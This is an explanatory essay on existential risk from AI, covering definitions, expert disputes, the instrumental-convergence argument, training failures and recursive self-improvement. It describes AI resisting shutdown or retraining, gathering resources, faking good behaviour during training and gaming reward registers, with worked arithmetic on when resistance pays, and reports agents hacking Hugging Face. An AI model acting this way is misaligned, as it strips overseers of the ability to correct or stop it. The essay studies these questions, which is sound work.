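# Existential risk from advanced AI: the arguments, the dispute, and the social causes of pessimism and protest

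## What existential risk from AI means, and who is arguing about it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Some researchers who build these systems, and some heads of the companies that employ them, take the possibility seriously enough to ask for slower development. Others in the field think the risk is remote or the case for it is badly argued. The dispute is about both whether the danger is real and why people have come to believe in it, and people often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

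### What counts as existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, defined a risk as existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. He excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

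In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) counts as existential any event that is about as bad as early extinction, or worse. She specifies early extinction because humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. She also argues that the end of the human species need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view, since our descendants might evolve into a different species, or intelligent and sentient machines might take our place. She therefore refers instead to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Her definition uses this as a benchmark so that it also covers other cases that worry people in the field about as much, such as a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a worldwide totalitarian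 regime that never ends. Greaves concedes that the benchmark is disputed, since on some theories about the value of future lives, extinction is not enormously bad.

The word "permanent" makes these definitions hard to apply, because nobody can observe permanence. Greaves imagines someone judging an AI-assisted world dictatorship shortly after it seizes power, when that person could not know whether it would last. She therefore leans towards defining existential catastrophe by what an event does to humanity's expected future, given the evidence at the time. Anyone who predicts an existential catastrophe from AI is predicting both a disaster and a failure to recover from it.

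Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the AI case into three endings:

- All living humans are dead.
- Some humans may survive, but they have lost for good the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but they have lost for good any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes.

(On this list, machines that replaced us would be a catastrophe however sentient they were. Greaves's impartial standard leaves that open. In public argument about AI, people nearly always mean the survival of actual humans.)

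Extinction and permanent disempowerment need different arguments. Humans live in scattered places and in very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would all fail. A financial collapse or a regional war would not kill everyone. Permanent disempowerment could happen without any disaster, if people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. But Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that handing over decisions is not disempowerment as long as people keep a realistic way to reverse the arrangement.

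"Loss of control" is a looser term than any of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either impossible or extremely costly. This definition includes cases where people recover. If governments had to switch off half the world's data centres for a month to stop a runaway program, they would have lost control for a while, but humanity would still have its future. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes deliberate human decisions to release highly autonomous systems, and gradual change in which AI systems acquire increasing economic, cultural and governmental influence. Writers on the subject call this gradual change "gradual disempowerment" when people cannot undo it.

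Present harms are the damage that AI already does or soon will. For example, a hiring program may mark down minority applicants, or a scammer may use a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites more than 1,000 cases in the AI Incident Database, a register of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Such cases are not an existential risk, however many there are, because humanity can recover from them. Humanity could also recover from some much larger disasters. In *How AI could put humanity at risk*, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that within months a swarm of AI programs could be capable of taking over the internet and doing billions of dollars of damage. Attacks of that kind on power grids or water systems could kill people without ending humanity, and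 some experts think such a takeover is far-fetched.

Still, the same technology can cause present harm and pose an existential risk. AI surveillance is a present harm when a prison uses it to monitor inmates' phone calls, and it becomes an existential risk if it lets a regime make itself impossible to remove.

### AGI, superintelligence, alignment and p(doom)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual tasks. For example, a single AGI could do an accountant's work one month and pick up a paralegal's the next, about as well as a competent person. Superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including physics, military strategy, programming and negotiation. A chess program that beats every living player is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

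Definitions vary, and journalists often treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. The Los Angeles Times, for instance, says superintelligent AI is often called AGI. The difference matters because many extinction arguments concern superintelligence, and a person can expect AGI soon while doubting that superintelligence will follow quickly, or ever.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. A misaligned AI pursues aims they did not intend. For example, a customer-service program rewarded for closing complaints quickly might close them without solving anything. The famous example is Bostrom's paper-clip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a very capable AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible converts the Earth, and then parts of space, into paper-clip factories. The AI harms people because they are in the way of its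 goal, not out of malice. Whether real systems would behave like this depends largely on two contested claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals require many of the same means, such as survival and resources.

AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse as well as misalignment. An AI that did exactly what its user asked could help that user design a pathogen. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent voice on AI safety, distinguished between these risks in *Doomsday tech*, a news agency report carried by the Bangladeshi paper Prothom Alo. He said that his existential fears do not concern current systems and that he considers human misuse the greater risk for the next year or two.

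"P(doom)" is slang for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In September 2026, for example, Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Figures like this are hard to compare because people estimate the chances of different events over different periods. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, a further 5% chance that by then it has permanently taken control and left people alive, and a further 10% chance of one or the other after 2036. She could truthfully give her p(doom) as 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on which outcomes and years she counts.

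Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the same news agency that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". He has a point, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. But a probability can also express how confident a person is, and p(doom) figures are best read as reports of belief, which other people may or may not have good reason to share.

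### From Good's paper to the warnings of 2026

The worry is older than the technology. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines, if people ever built them, would at some stage take control. The main steps since then are these:

- In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".
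- In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which set out to speed AI up, turned to its dangers from 2005, and in 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book that set out the argument for existential danger at length.
- In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of leading American laboratories, signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
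- In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a fair summary of its thesis about superintelligence.
- In July 2026 OpenAI found that its own AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI's builders themselves believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

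Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention "that man need ever make", provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the later dispute is about that condition, which retellings sometimes leave out. Gizmodo, for example, quoted only the first part.

### Who is arguing

Researchers who expect catastrophe, of whom Yudkowsky and Soares are the best known, hold that extinction is the default outcome if developers carry on as they are. Most people who work on AI safety, inside and outside the companies, think catastrophe is possible but preventable, and that the outcome depends on technical work and regulation not yet done. Sceptics doubt the arguments themselves. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, for example, sees no reason why a machine would have a drive to preserve itself unless somebody built one in. Critics who focus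 on present harms say that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and from machines that discriminate against minorities. The companies, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, warn about the technology while racing to build it. Anthropic defends this by arguing that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. Campaigners press governments to pause or ban the most advanced work.

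The groups overlap, and a person's employer is a poor guide to his or her views. MIRI is a research institute, but since 2023 it has put public communication and policy near the top of its priorities. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, dismisses the doomsday scenarios and also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he accused them of gambling with people's lives.

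The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the disagreement mostly to different predictions about how capable AI systems will become, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. Some experts find loss of control implausible on those grounds. Others think it likely enough, given how bad it could be, to deserve attention now. People also disagree about moral questions, especially how to weigh a possible catastrophe against harm to people today, but two people with identical values could still disagree sharply about the risk.

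### Reasons and causes

A reason for a belief makes it more likely to be true, while a cause of a belief is whatever led a person to hold it. Sometimes one thing is both, as when a scan leads a doctor to conclude that a bone is broken. Often the two are different. If an insurance salesman working on commission tells a homeowner that her house stands on a flood plain, he causes her to worry, but whether the house will flood depends on the river. To judge the risk, she should check the flood map rather than consider how the salesman is paid.

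The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating an account of where a belief came from as proof that it is true or false. It is common in the AI dispute. Guerrero-Saade told the Los Angeles Times that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water", and added that AI laboratories find them tempting because they help to recruit a certain type of person. To support the first claim, he would have to show which step of which argument fails. His point about recruitment may be correct, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. The same is true of the charge that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth a large investment, which Prothom Alo reported as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public.

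Fear of AI could be justified even if it spread through films or the grants of a few rich donors, and an optimist who owns shares in an AI company could still be right. People use commercial interest to explain both attitudes, which ought to make us wary of how easily such explanations come.

Causes do matter when people have to take somebody's word for something. Most readers cannot check a technical argument about AI, so they lean on the fact that an expert believes it. How far that fact should move them depends on how much more likely the expert would be to give a warning if the danger were real than if it were not. In the usual notation,

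odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | danger) ÷ P(warning | no danger).

A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real starts with odds of 1 to 9. If experts are three times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, their warning raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. If a company would issue the same warning either way, because it helps with recruitment or share sales, the reader should stay at 10%. Discovering a motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it gives the reader no reason to drop below 10%. A hundred signatories who all took their view from one book are likewise not a hundred independent witnesses, though the book may be right.

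So different kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Arguments and the observed behaviour of AI systems matter most for judging whether the danger is real. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. For example, a test in which an AI evades a shutdown command is evidence about evasion, but it provides very little evidence about whether humanity could recover afterwards. Surveys of experts bear on the question only indirectly, and only as far as the experts know something that others do not.

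Opinion polls measure how many people believe AI poses an existential risk, but a single poll cannot show what persuaded them. Experiments can, if researchers show a message to a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who did not see it, though an effect measured minutes later may not last. Studies of news coverage establish what audiences could have read or watched, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Interviews, fieldwork inside groups, and case reports can trace how a particular person became convinced, and they give the most detail but cover the fewest people.

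## Whether a very capable AI would turn against people

The paper-clip maximiser illustrates a more general argument about why a very capable AI might turn against people. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Nick Bostrom refined it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their 2025 book on it. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

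1. Some very capable AIs will pursue goals, which means that they will choose actions by predicting what those actions will bring about.
2. A very capable AI could have almost any goal.
3. Training does not reliably give an AI the goal that its makers intended.
4. For most goals, an AI will do better if it keeps running, keeps the goal it has, and gains resources and influence.
5. Therefore a very capable AI with an unintended goal would have a reason to resist people who try to switch it off, change its goal or limit what it can use.

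In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that unless its designers were very careful, a chess-playing robot would stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. That sounds absurd for any chess program on sale, but less so for one that also understands the world beyond the board, including its power supply and the people who pay for it.

### Whether AIs will have goals at all

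An ordinary chess program has a goal only in a limited sense. It searches through possible moves and picks the one that leads to the best positions. Being switched off is not a chess move, so the search does not consider it. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, makes this objection to Omohundro, arguing that the program's goal has no meaning outside its search space. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew on a similar idea to propose that developers build AI as a tool. A map program, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver but does nothing to make the driver take it.

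Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, also argued in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that people anthropomorphize superintelligence, picturing it as a single creature with plans of its own, because the intelligent things they know are animals that evolved to survive. He argued that developers could instead provide superhuman ability as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded job, such as translating a text, designing a circuit or choosing a chess move, and then stops.

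Omohundro argues that capable systems will tend to become goal-directed whatever their design, because inconsistent preferences make them waste resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will buy ticket after ticket and end up where it started with less money. A system that can rewrite itself would have reason to remove such loops. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of a single measure, its utility function.

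This argument shows less than it seems to. Bostrom, who accepts much of Omohundro's reasoning, points out that an agent has little reason to remove all its inconsistencies if it expects no one to exploit them. The theorem also allows very mundane utility functions. A map program that displays the best route and then waits could count as maximising the quality of the displayed route.

The better reply to Karnofsky and Drexler is that many customers want software that finishes a job rather than advises on it, so companies now sell AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were clearly not confined to a narrow domain such as chess. Developers could still build Drexler's services, but they would have to choose them over agents that customers find more useful.

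Still, an agent that spends an afternoon fixing software need not have any goal that lasts beyond that afternoon, and the rest of the argument is mostly about longer-term goals. Researchers can test whether an AI has such goals by changing its circumstances and seeing whether it keeps steering towards the same outcome.

### Capability and goals

Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom took the name from geometry because he pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI with a great deal of that skill could have the final goal of calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

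In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine an alien who pays a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many paperclips, although hardly anyone cares about paperclips for their own sake. An AI that did care about them could reason the same way. Similarly, the chess robot could be brilliant at everything that helps it win without ever considering chess a waste of time.

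Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom answers with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild headache today. We may well call him irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and what an AI does in the world depends on its planning. Even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational agent, a powerful AI could lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

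The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its proponents mean a general intelligence that can think about anything when they say an AI could outwit humanity, but only skill at finding ways to achieve a goal when they say it could keep a silly one. Müller and Cannon argue that an AI that can think about anything can also think about whether its goal is worth having, as people do.

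The chess robot can think about its goal without giving it up. It would have to judge chess by some standard, and if winning at chess is the only thing it cares about, it will judge chess favourably. The objection is stronger against an AI with many half-formed goals, because it could use some of them to criticise others. People have goals like this, and trained AIs may too.

Critics also complain that people defend the thesis in a modest form and then use it in a strong one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together with the stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between the two. *What is the orthogonality thesis?*, an explainer, reports the AI researcher Nora Belrose's view that the thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on how one reads it.

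Careful defenders of the orthogonality thesis stick to its modest form. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the claim is only that possible AI designs include some that make paperclips and some that are nice. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version partly by describing idealised agents that no real computer could run.

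Because premise 2 is a conceptual claim about what could exist, experiments on today's AIs could hardly refute it. It also doesn't establish how likely an AI is to be dangerous. It only removes one reason for comfort, the hope that a machine clever enough to threaten us would be too wise to do so.

### What training produces

The probability has to come from premise 3. Developers of modern AI do not write a goal into the system. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, score the outputs it produces, and use a program to adjust the numbers slightly so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Soares told the magazine Persuasion that AI is therefore grown rather than built. The developers can see every number and observe what the system does, but they cannot clearly tell from either what goal it has, if it has one.

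Suppose the chess robot's developers want it to win fair games against willing opponents, and suppose they give it a point each time a register inside it records a win. At least two things can go wrong, and *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of ways in which misaligned AI might cause a catastrophe, uses both to sort the theories it covers:

- In specification gaming, the AI gets a high score in a way that its makers did not want. The robot might find a way to raise the number in the register without playing chess.
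- In goal misgeneralisation, the AI learns a goal that happens to match the intended one during training and differs from it elsewhere. If the training opponents always resigned when they were losing, the robot might learn to make opponents resign. Against a human, threats would serve that goal too.

Omohundro himself says the register problem goes away if designers state the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. That works if they can write the goal in directly. If they can only reward behaviour, they have to hope that the robot learns the right goal from the rewards, and the right goal and a wrong one might earn the same score until the robot finds the register.

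Yudkowsky and Soares support premise 3 with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them do so by leading them to nourishing food. After people invented biscuits and crisps, the same taste led them to unhealthy food. As Soares put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking, "You don't get what you train for." He expects that an AI's helpfulness today will likewise probably not carry over once it has far more options.

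Pope disputes the analogy with evolution in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it directly and instead gave them substitutes such as hunger and lust. A modern AI learns concepts such as honesty, kindness and consent from a vast amount of human writing, so its makers can train it to value the concepts they have in mind.

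An AI could understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con artist understands his victim. Pope's point still weakens the analogy with evolution, because training has at least one route to the intended goal that evolution lacked. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested selective breeding as a closer comparison. He thinks that if careful people kept breeding animals for both intelligence and friendliness, and checked the results as they went, the friendliness would probably last until the animals were well beyond human ability.

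The economist Robin Hanson worries that the analogy applies too broadly. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he takes the book's core claim to be that you can infer little from a mind's training about what it will want in other circumstances. That claim would seem to apply to any great change, including the changes that will separate us from our distant descendants, yet few people conclude that they should prevent those descendants from existing.

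Evolution shows that a training process can produce a mind that cares about something other than what the process selected for. But it is only one case, and we can't infer from it how often this will happen when the trainers are watching and can try again.

A very capable AI might also have options that nobody thought of during training. Conitzer imagines ants that had somehow aligned humans with their interests. The ants could have given instructions about crumbs and nests, but not about motorways or pesticides, because they had no concept of either. If he is right, people could approve of everything an AI does with the options they understand and still not know what it would do with the others.

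#### Counting the possible goals

Some writers argue for premise 3 by comparing the number of good and bad goals an AI could have. MIRI's *The problem* (2025), an introduction to the subject from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, says that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. It is easy to conclude from this that a trained AI will probably end up with a bad one.

Belrose and Pope criticised this kind of reasoning in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly disputed the narrower claim that an AI would probably learn to fake good behaviour during training, but their objection applies more widely. They pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never learn anything useful.

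Suppose a network has to learn a yes-or-no rule covering 1,024 possible inputs, and its trainers show it the right answers for 1,000 of them. The remaining 24 can be answered in 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways, only one of which is entirely correct. If every rule that fits the training data were equally likely, the network would do no better than a coin toss on the inputs it had not seen. Real networks often do far better because training makes some rules more likely than others.

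Defenders of the counting argument reply that one should weight each goal by how readily training produces it. Networks tend to learn simple rules, which helps to explain why they work on new inputs, but the simplest goal that fits the rewards may not be the intended one. For example, "make the register go up" is arguably simpler than "win fair games against people who want to play".

This is a reasonable reply, but it changes the argument. The number of bad goals no longer matters, and the question becomes the empirical one of which goals training tends to produce. MIRI's text correctly warns against a matching optimistic mistake, which is to assume that if we don't know what a superintelligence would do, a good outcome is as likely as a bad one.

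#### How close the goal has to be

Even if training never produces exactly the intended goal, the difference may not matter. A chess robot that slightly prefers knights to bishops has an unintended goal but is not dangerous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which is partly a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks safety requires enough control over an AI's motives and options that people can safely use its labour. This is a lower standard than building an AI to which we could hand over the future.

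Premise 3 is thus an empirical claim, and the most important one in the argument. Lawfare's review of the book lists the difficulty of alignment first among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. Researchers can train AIs, change the circumstances and observe what happens, but they can do this only with existing systems, and the argument is about future systems that will be much more capable.

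### Survival, resources and influence

Premise 4 is instrumental convergence. Bostrom names five things that would help an agent with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping its goal unchanged, becoming smarter, getting better technology, and acquiring resources. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge. He notes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

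Some arithmetic shows how this works for the chess robot. Say it expects to win 1,000 games a year for the next ten years if it stays on, and none if its owners switch it off. If it cares only about the number of wins and has a 1% chance of stopping its owners, then

- complying is worth 0 wins, and
- resisting is worth 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 wins.

The robot resists, although nobody gave it a fear of death. If the owners wanted to replace it with a faster robot that had the same goal and would win 20,000 games, the old robot should let them, since the number of wins would go up. This is why Bostrom thinks that for software the goal's survival is in a sense more fundamental than the machine's. If the owners wanted to make the robot play draughts as well, it would object, because that would leave less time for chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) uses nearly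 the same example.

#### The drive to dominate

LeCun thinks these arguments confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans have this desire because they evolved as social animals that competed for mates and status. They argued that machines, which have no such history, would not want to rule just because they were intelligent.

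Proponents accept most of this. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) agrees that there is no reason to expect machines to lust for power, but adds that nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) makes the same point about survival: a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay switched on, because it can't play once it is off.

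LeCun's second answer is that nobody sensible would build a machine with such a bare goal and no safeguards. Suppose the designers add a safeguard to the earlier example by making the robot count each act of resistance as a loss of 1,000 wins. With a 1% chance of success, resisting is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900, so the robot complies. If it becomes more capable and its chance of success rises to 20%, resisting is worth 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, so it resists. A larger penalty would fix this, and an absolute ban on resisting would fix it more thoroughly.

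So LeCun is right that safeguards can remove the motive. Whether they do depends again on premise 3, because developers who cannot reliably train an AI to have the goal they want may not be able to reliably train it to have the safeguards either.

#### How many goals converge

Other critics doubt that the convergence is as wide as Bostrom says. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that such agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more options later. He found no general tendency towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

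To illustrate the tendency to keep options open, suppose the robot can reach one outcome if it shuts down and three if it stays on, and we rank the four at random. The best outcome will be among the three in 75% of rankings, so a random goal usually favours staying on. But the figure depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the world could go three different ways after the robot shuts down, and the robot cares which, staying on is best only half the time. The robot might well serve a goal like "let people decide" best by shutting down.

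A defender can reply that nobody will pick an AI's goals at random. Companies train agents to earn money, write software and win contracts, and computing power and continued operation plainly help with those goals. I think this is correct, but it depends on which goals companies are likely to train for, while the original claim was about nearly any goal.

Bostrom's own caveats support the same conclusion. An agent may not find gathering resources worth the effort if it lacks the technology to do so easily, and equally powerful rivals may already have taken everything. But he thinks a modest-sounding goal offers less protection than one might expect. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources forever to check the count, as long as checking didn't interfere with its other goals.

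Premise 4 is partly conceptual. Given a goal and a situation, one can work out by reasoning alone whether survival or money would help achieve the goal. Experiments can test whether the AIs that companies build have goals that these would help achieve, and whether the AIs pursue them for that reason.

### From a reason to a conflict

If the premises are true of the chess robot, it has a reason to resist its owners, because they might switch it off or retrain it, and they use electricity that it could use to play more chess. Bostrom says that humans might threaten a superintelligence and are certainly physical resources. He also warns that an AI's good behaviour could be temporary. An AI that wants to calculate pi may do best by cooperating with people while it depends on them, but it would behave differently as soon as it expected to calculate more digits without them.

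However, the conclusion that follows is fairly weak, because other reasons can outweigh a reason to resist, including a trained respect for instructions or the risk of failure. The robot might also be able to get what it wants by trade. It could offer its owners a share of the prize money in return for a longer lease on the building, and it would lose less that way than by going to war. Whether it would bother to bargain depends on how much stronger it is than its owners, which is a separate question from what it wants.

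Yudkowsky and Soares claim much more. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they hold that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Several sympathetic or half-sympathetic readers think the book does not establish this. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, whose reviewer agrees with about half of what they say, finds that their case needs two implicit premises in addition to the three the book defends at length. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of premises that the book never fully explains. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, which sets out the general argument in detail, calls it suggestive but not watertight.

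That seems about right for the part about motives. The premises show how a capable AI could come to oppose people without anyone intending it, and none of the objections rules this out. But the premises don't show that this is likely, because that depends mostly on what training produces.

### What 81 academic papers take for granted

Much of this argument developed in talks, books and blog posts. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied what academic authors assume about the same danger in peer-reviewed publications. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI" or uncontrollable AI. They got 233 results. They removed 45 duplicates, then discarded 78 items based on titles and abstracts and another 29 after a closer reading, which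 left 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper.

They found that a number of background assumptions kept coming up:

- Many papers treat AI as a competitor to humans and use its victories in games or its scores on standard tests as a sign of general ability.
- A considerable proportion link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and often assume that these will appear once the algorithms are good enough.
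- Papers slide from AI to AGI without a clear definition of AGI or an account of how to get there.
- Many treat the future as something one can calculate. One paper, for example, suggested that a certain type of AI agent could cut the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%.
- Some expect control to disappear suddenly.
- Almost none discuss chips, data centres, investment, politics or who owns the technology.

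The assumption about consciousness is a weakness in the papers that make it, but the five-step argument above does not depend on it. Bostrom's sand-counting AI could take over the beach without feeling anything. The missing economics matters more, even for the question of an AI's motives, because whether developers build agents or tools, and what they train them to do, depends on who is paying and what for.

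Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are better described as speculative "wishful worries" than as plausible trajectories that policymakers should prioritize. Their method can't establish this, because an assumption that an author doesn't defend may still be true, and checking it would require examining the assumption directly. They also report their findings with words such as "many" and "considerable" rather than counts, so a reader can't tell whether a given assumption appears in 20 of the papers or in 60.

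Their choice of databases left out most books and blog posts, and they acknowledge that it probably also missed some scientific views. The search could not have included Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which came out a year later. But their complaint that the field is muddled has some support from people who take the danger seriously. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Solving the Right Problem*, a joint project with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, observes that nobody has compiled a consolidated overview of how researchers think AI would lead to catastrophe, and that people working on the problem may be relying on different accounts without realising it.

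## Whether AI could take control from humanity, and how fast

An AI that has a reason to resist people is dangerous only if it might succeed. A chess robot with a 1% chance of stopping its owners is a nuisance, but a 90% chance would make it a serious threat. Many people who expect a takeover think AI's chance of success will rise this much quickly, because AI systems will do the research that improves AI.

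I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

A series of machines that each design a better successor does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. It depends on how the size of the improvements changes from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the next manages a 5% improvement, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

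### How AI research feeds on itself

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a process involving AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, in which the gains from one round help to produce the next. It doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. For example, engineers at an AI company might have an agent write and test fifty changes to their training software overnight, then use the best three to train the next model, which makes a better agent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this kind of assistance from a process that AI systems carry out mostly by themselves over many rounds.

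Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a loop would keep speeding up even if the company added no more staff or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and keep "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which ability goes to infinity in a finite time. The loop has three links:

- Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train an AI of a given ability. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so the paper assumes that the two grow in proportion.
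- Efficiency raises ability. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score.
- Ability raises research effort, because a better AI does more of the research. This link is the hardest to measure.

The acceleration sustains itself if each gain produces a larger one the next time round the loop. On these figures, that would require the 6.5 extra points to multiply research effort by more than 2.7, or about 15% per point.

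The authors then estimate how much each point has raised engineers' productivity so far. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since said that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold, and the authors think the staff were very probably exaggerating. But they think the gain per point is rising.

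This result is sensitive to how fast efficiency grows, and estimates of that vary widely. The paper lists one estimate of tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it.

### Why the loop might fade

Cunningham and colleagues list several things that could run short, including human judgement, good data, and computing power for training and experiments. The time experiments take could also limit progress. Suppose a research project takes six weeks of thinking and programming and four weeks of running experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over four weeks, so it is only about two and a half times as fast overall. The economist Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has argued separately that limits on how much research can go on in parallel could delay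 an explosion even after AI automates the work.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If training has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. Some parts also have a ceiling. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up, then slows when it reaches a stage that AI can't help with.

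On the other hand, a more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips. This second loop could relieve some of the shortages, but it runs more slowly because data centres take time to build.

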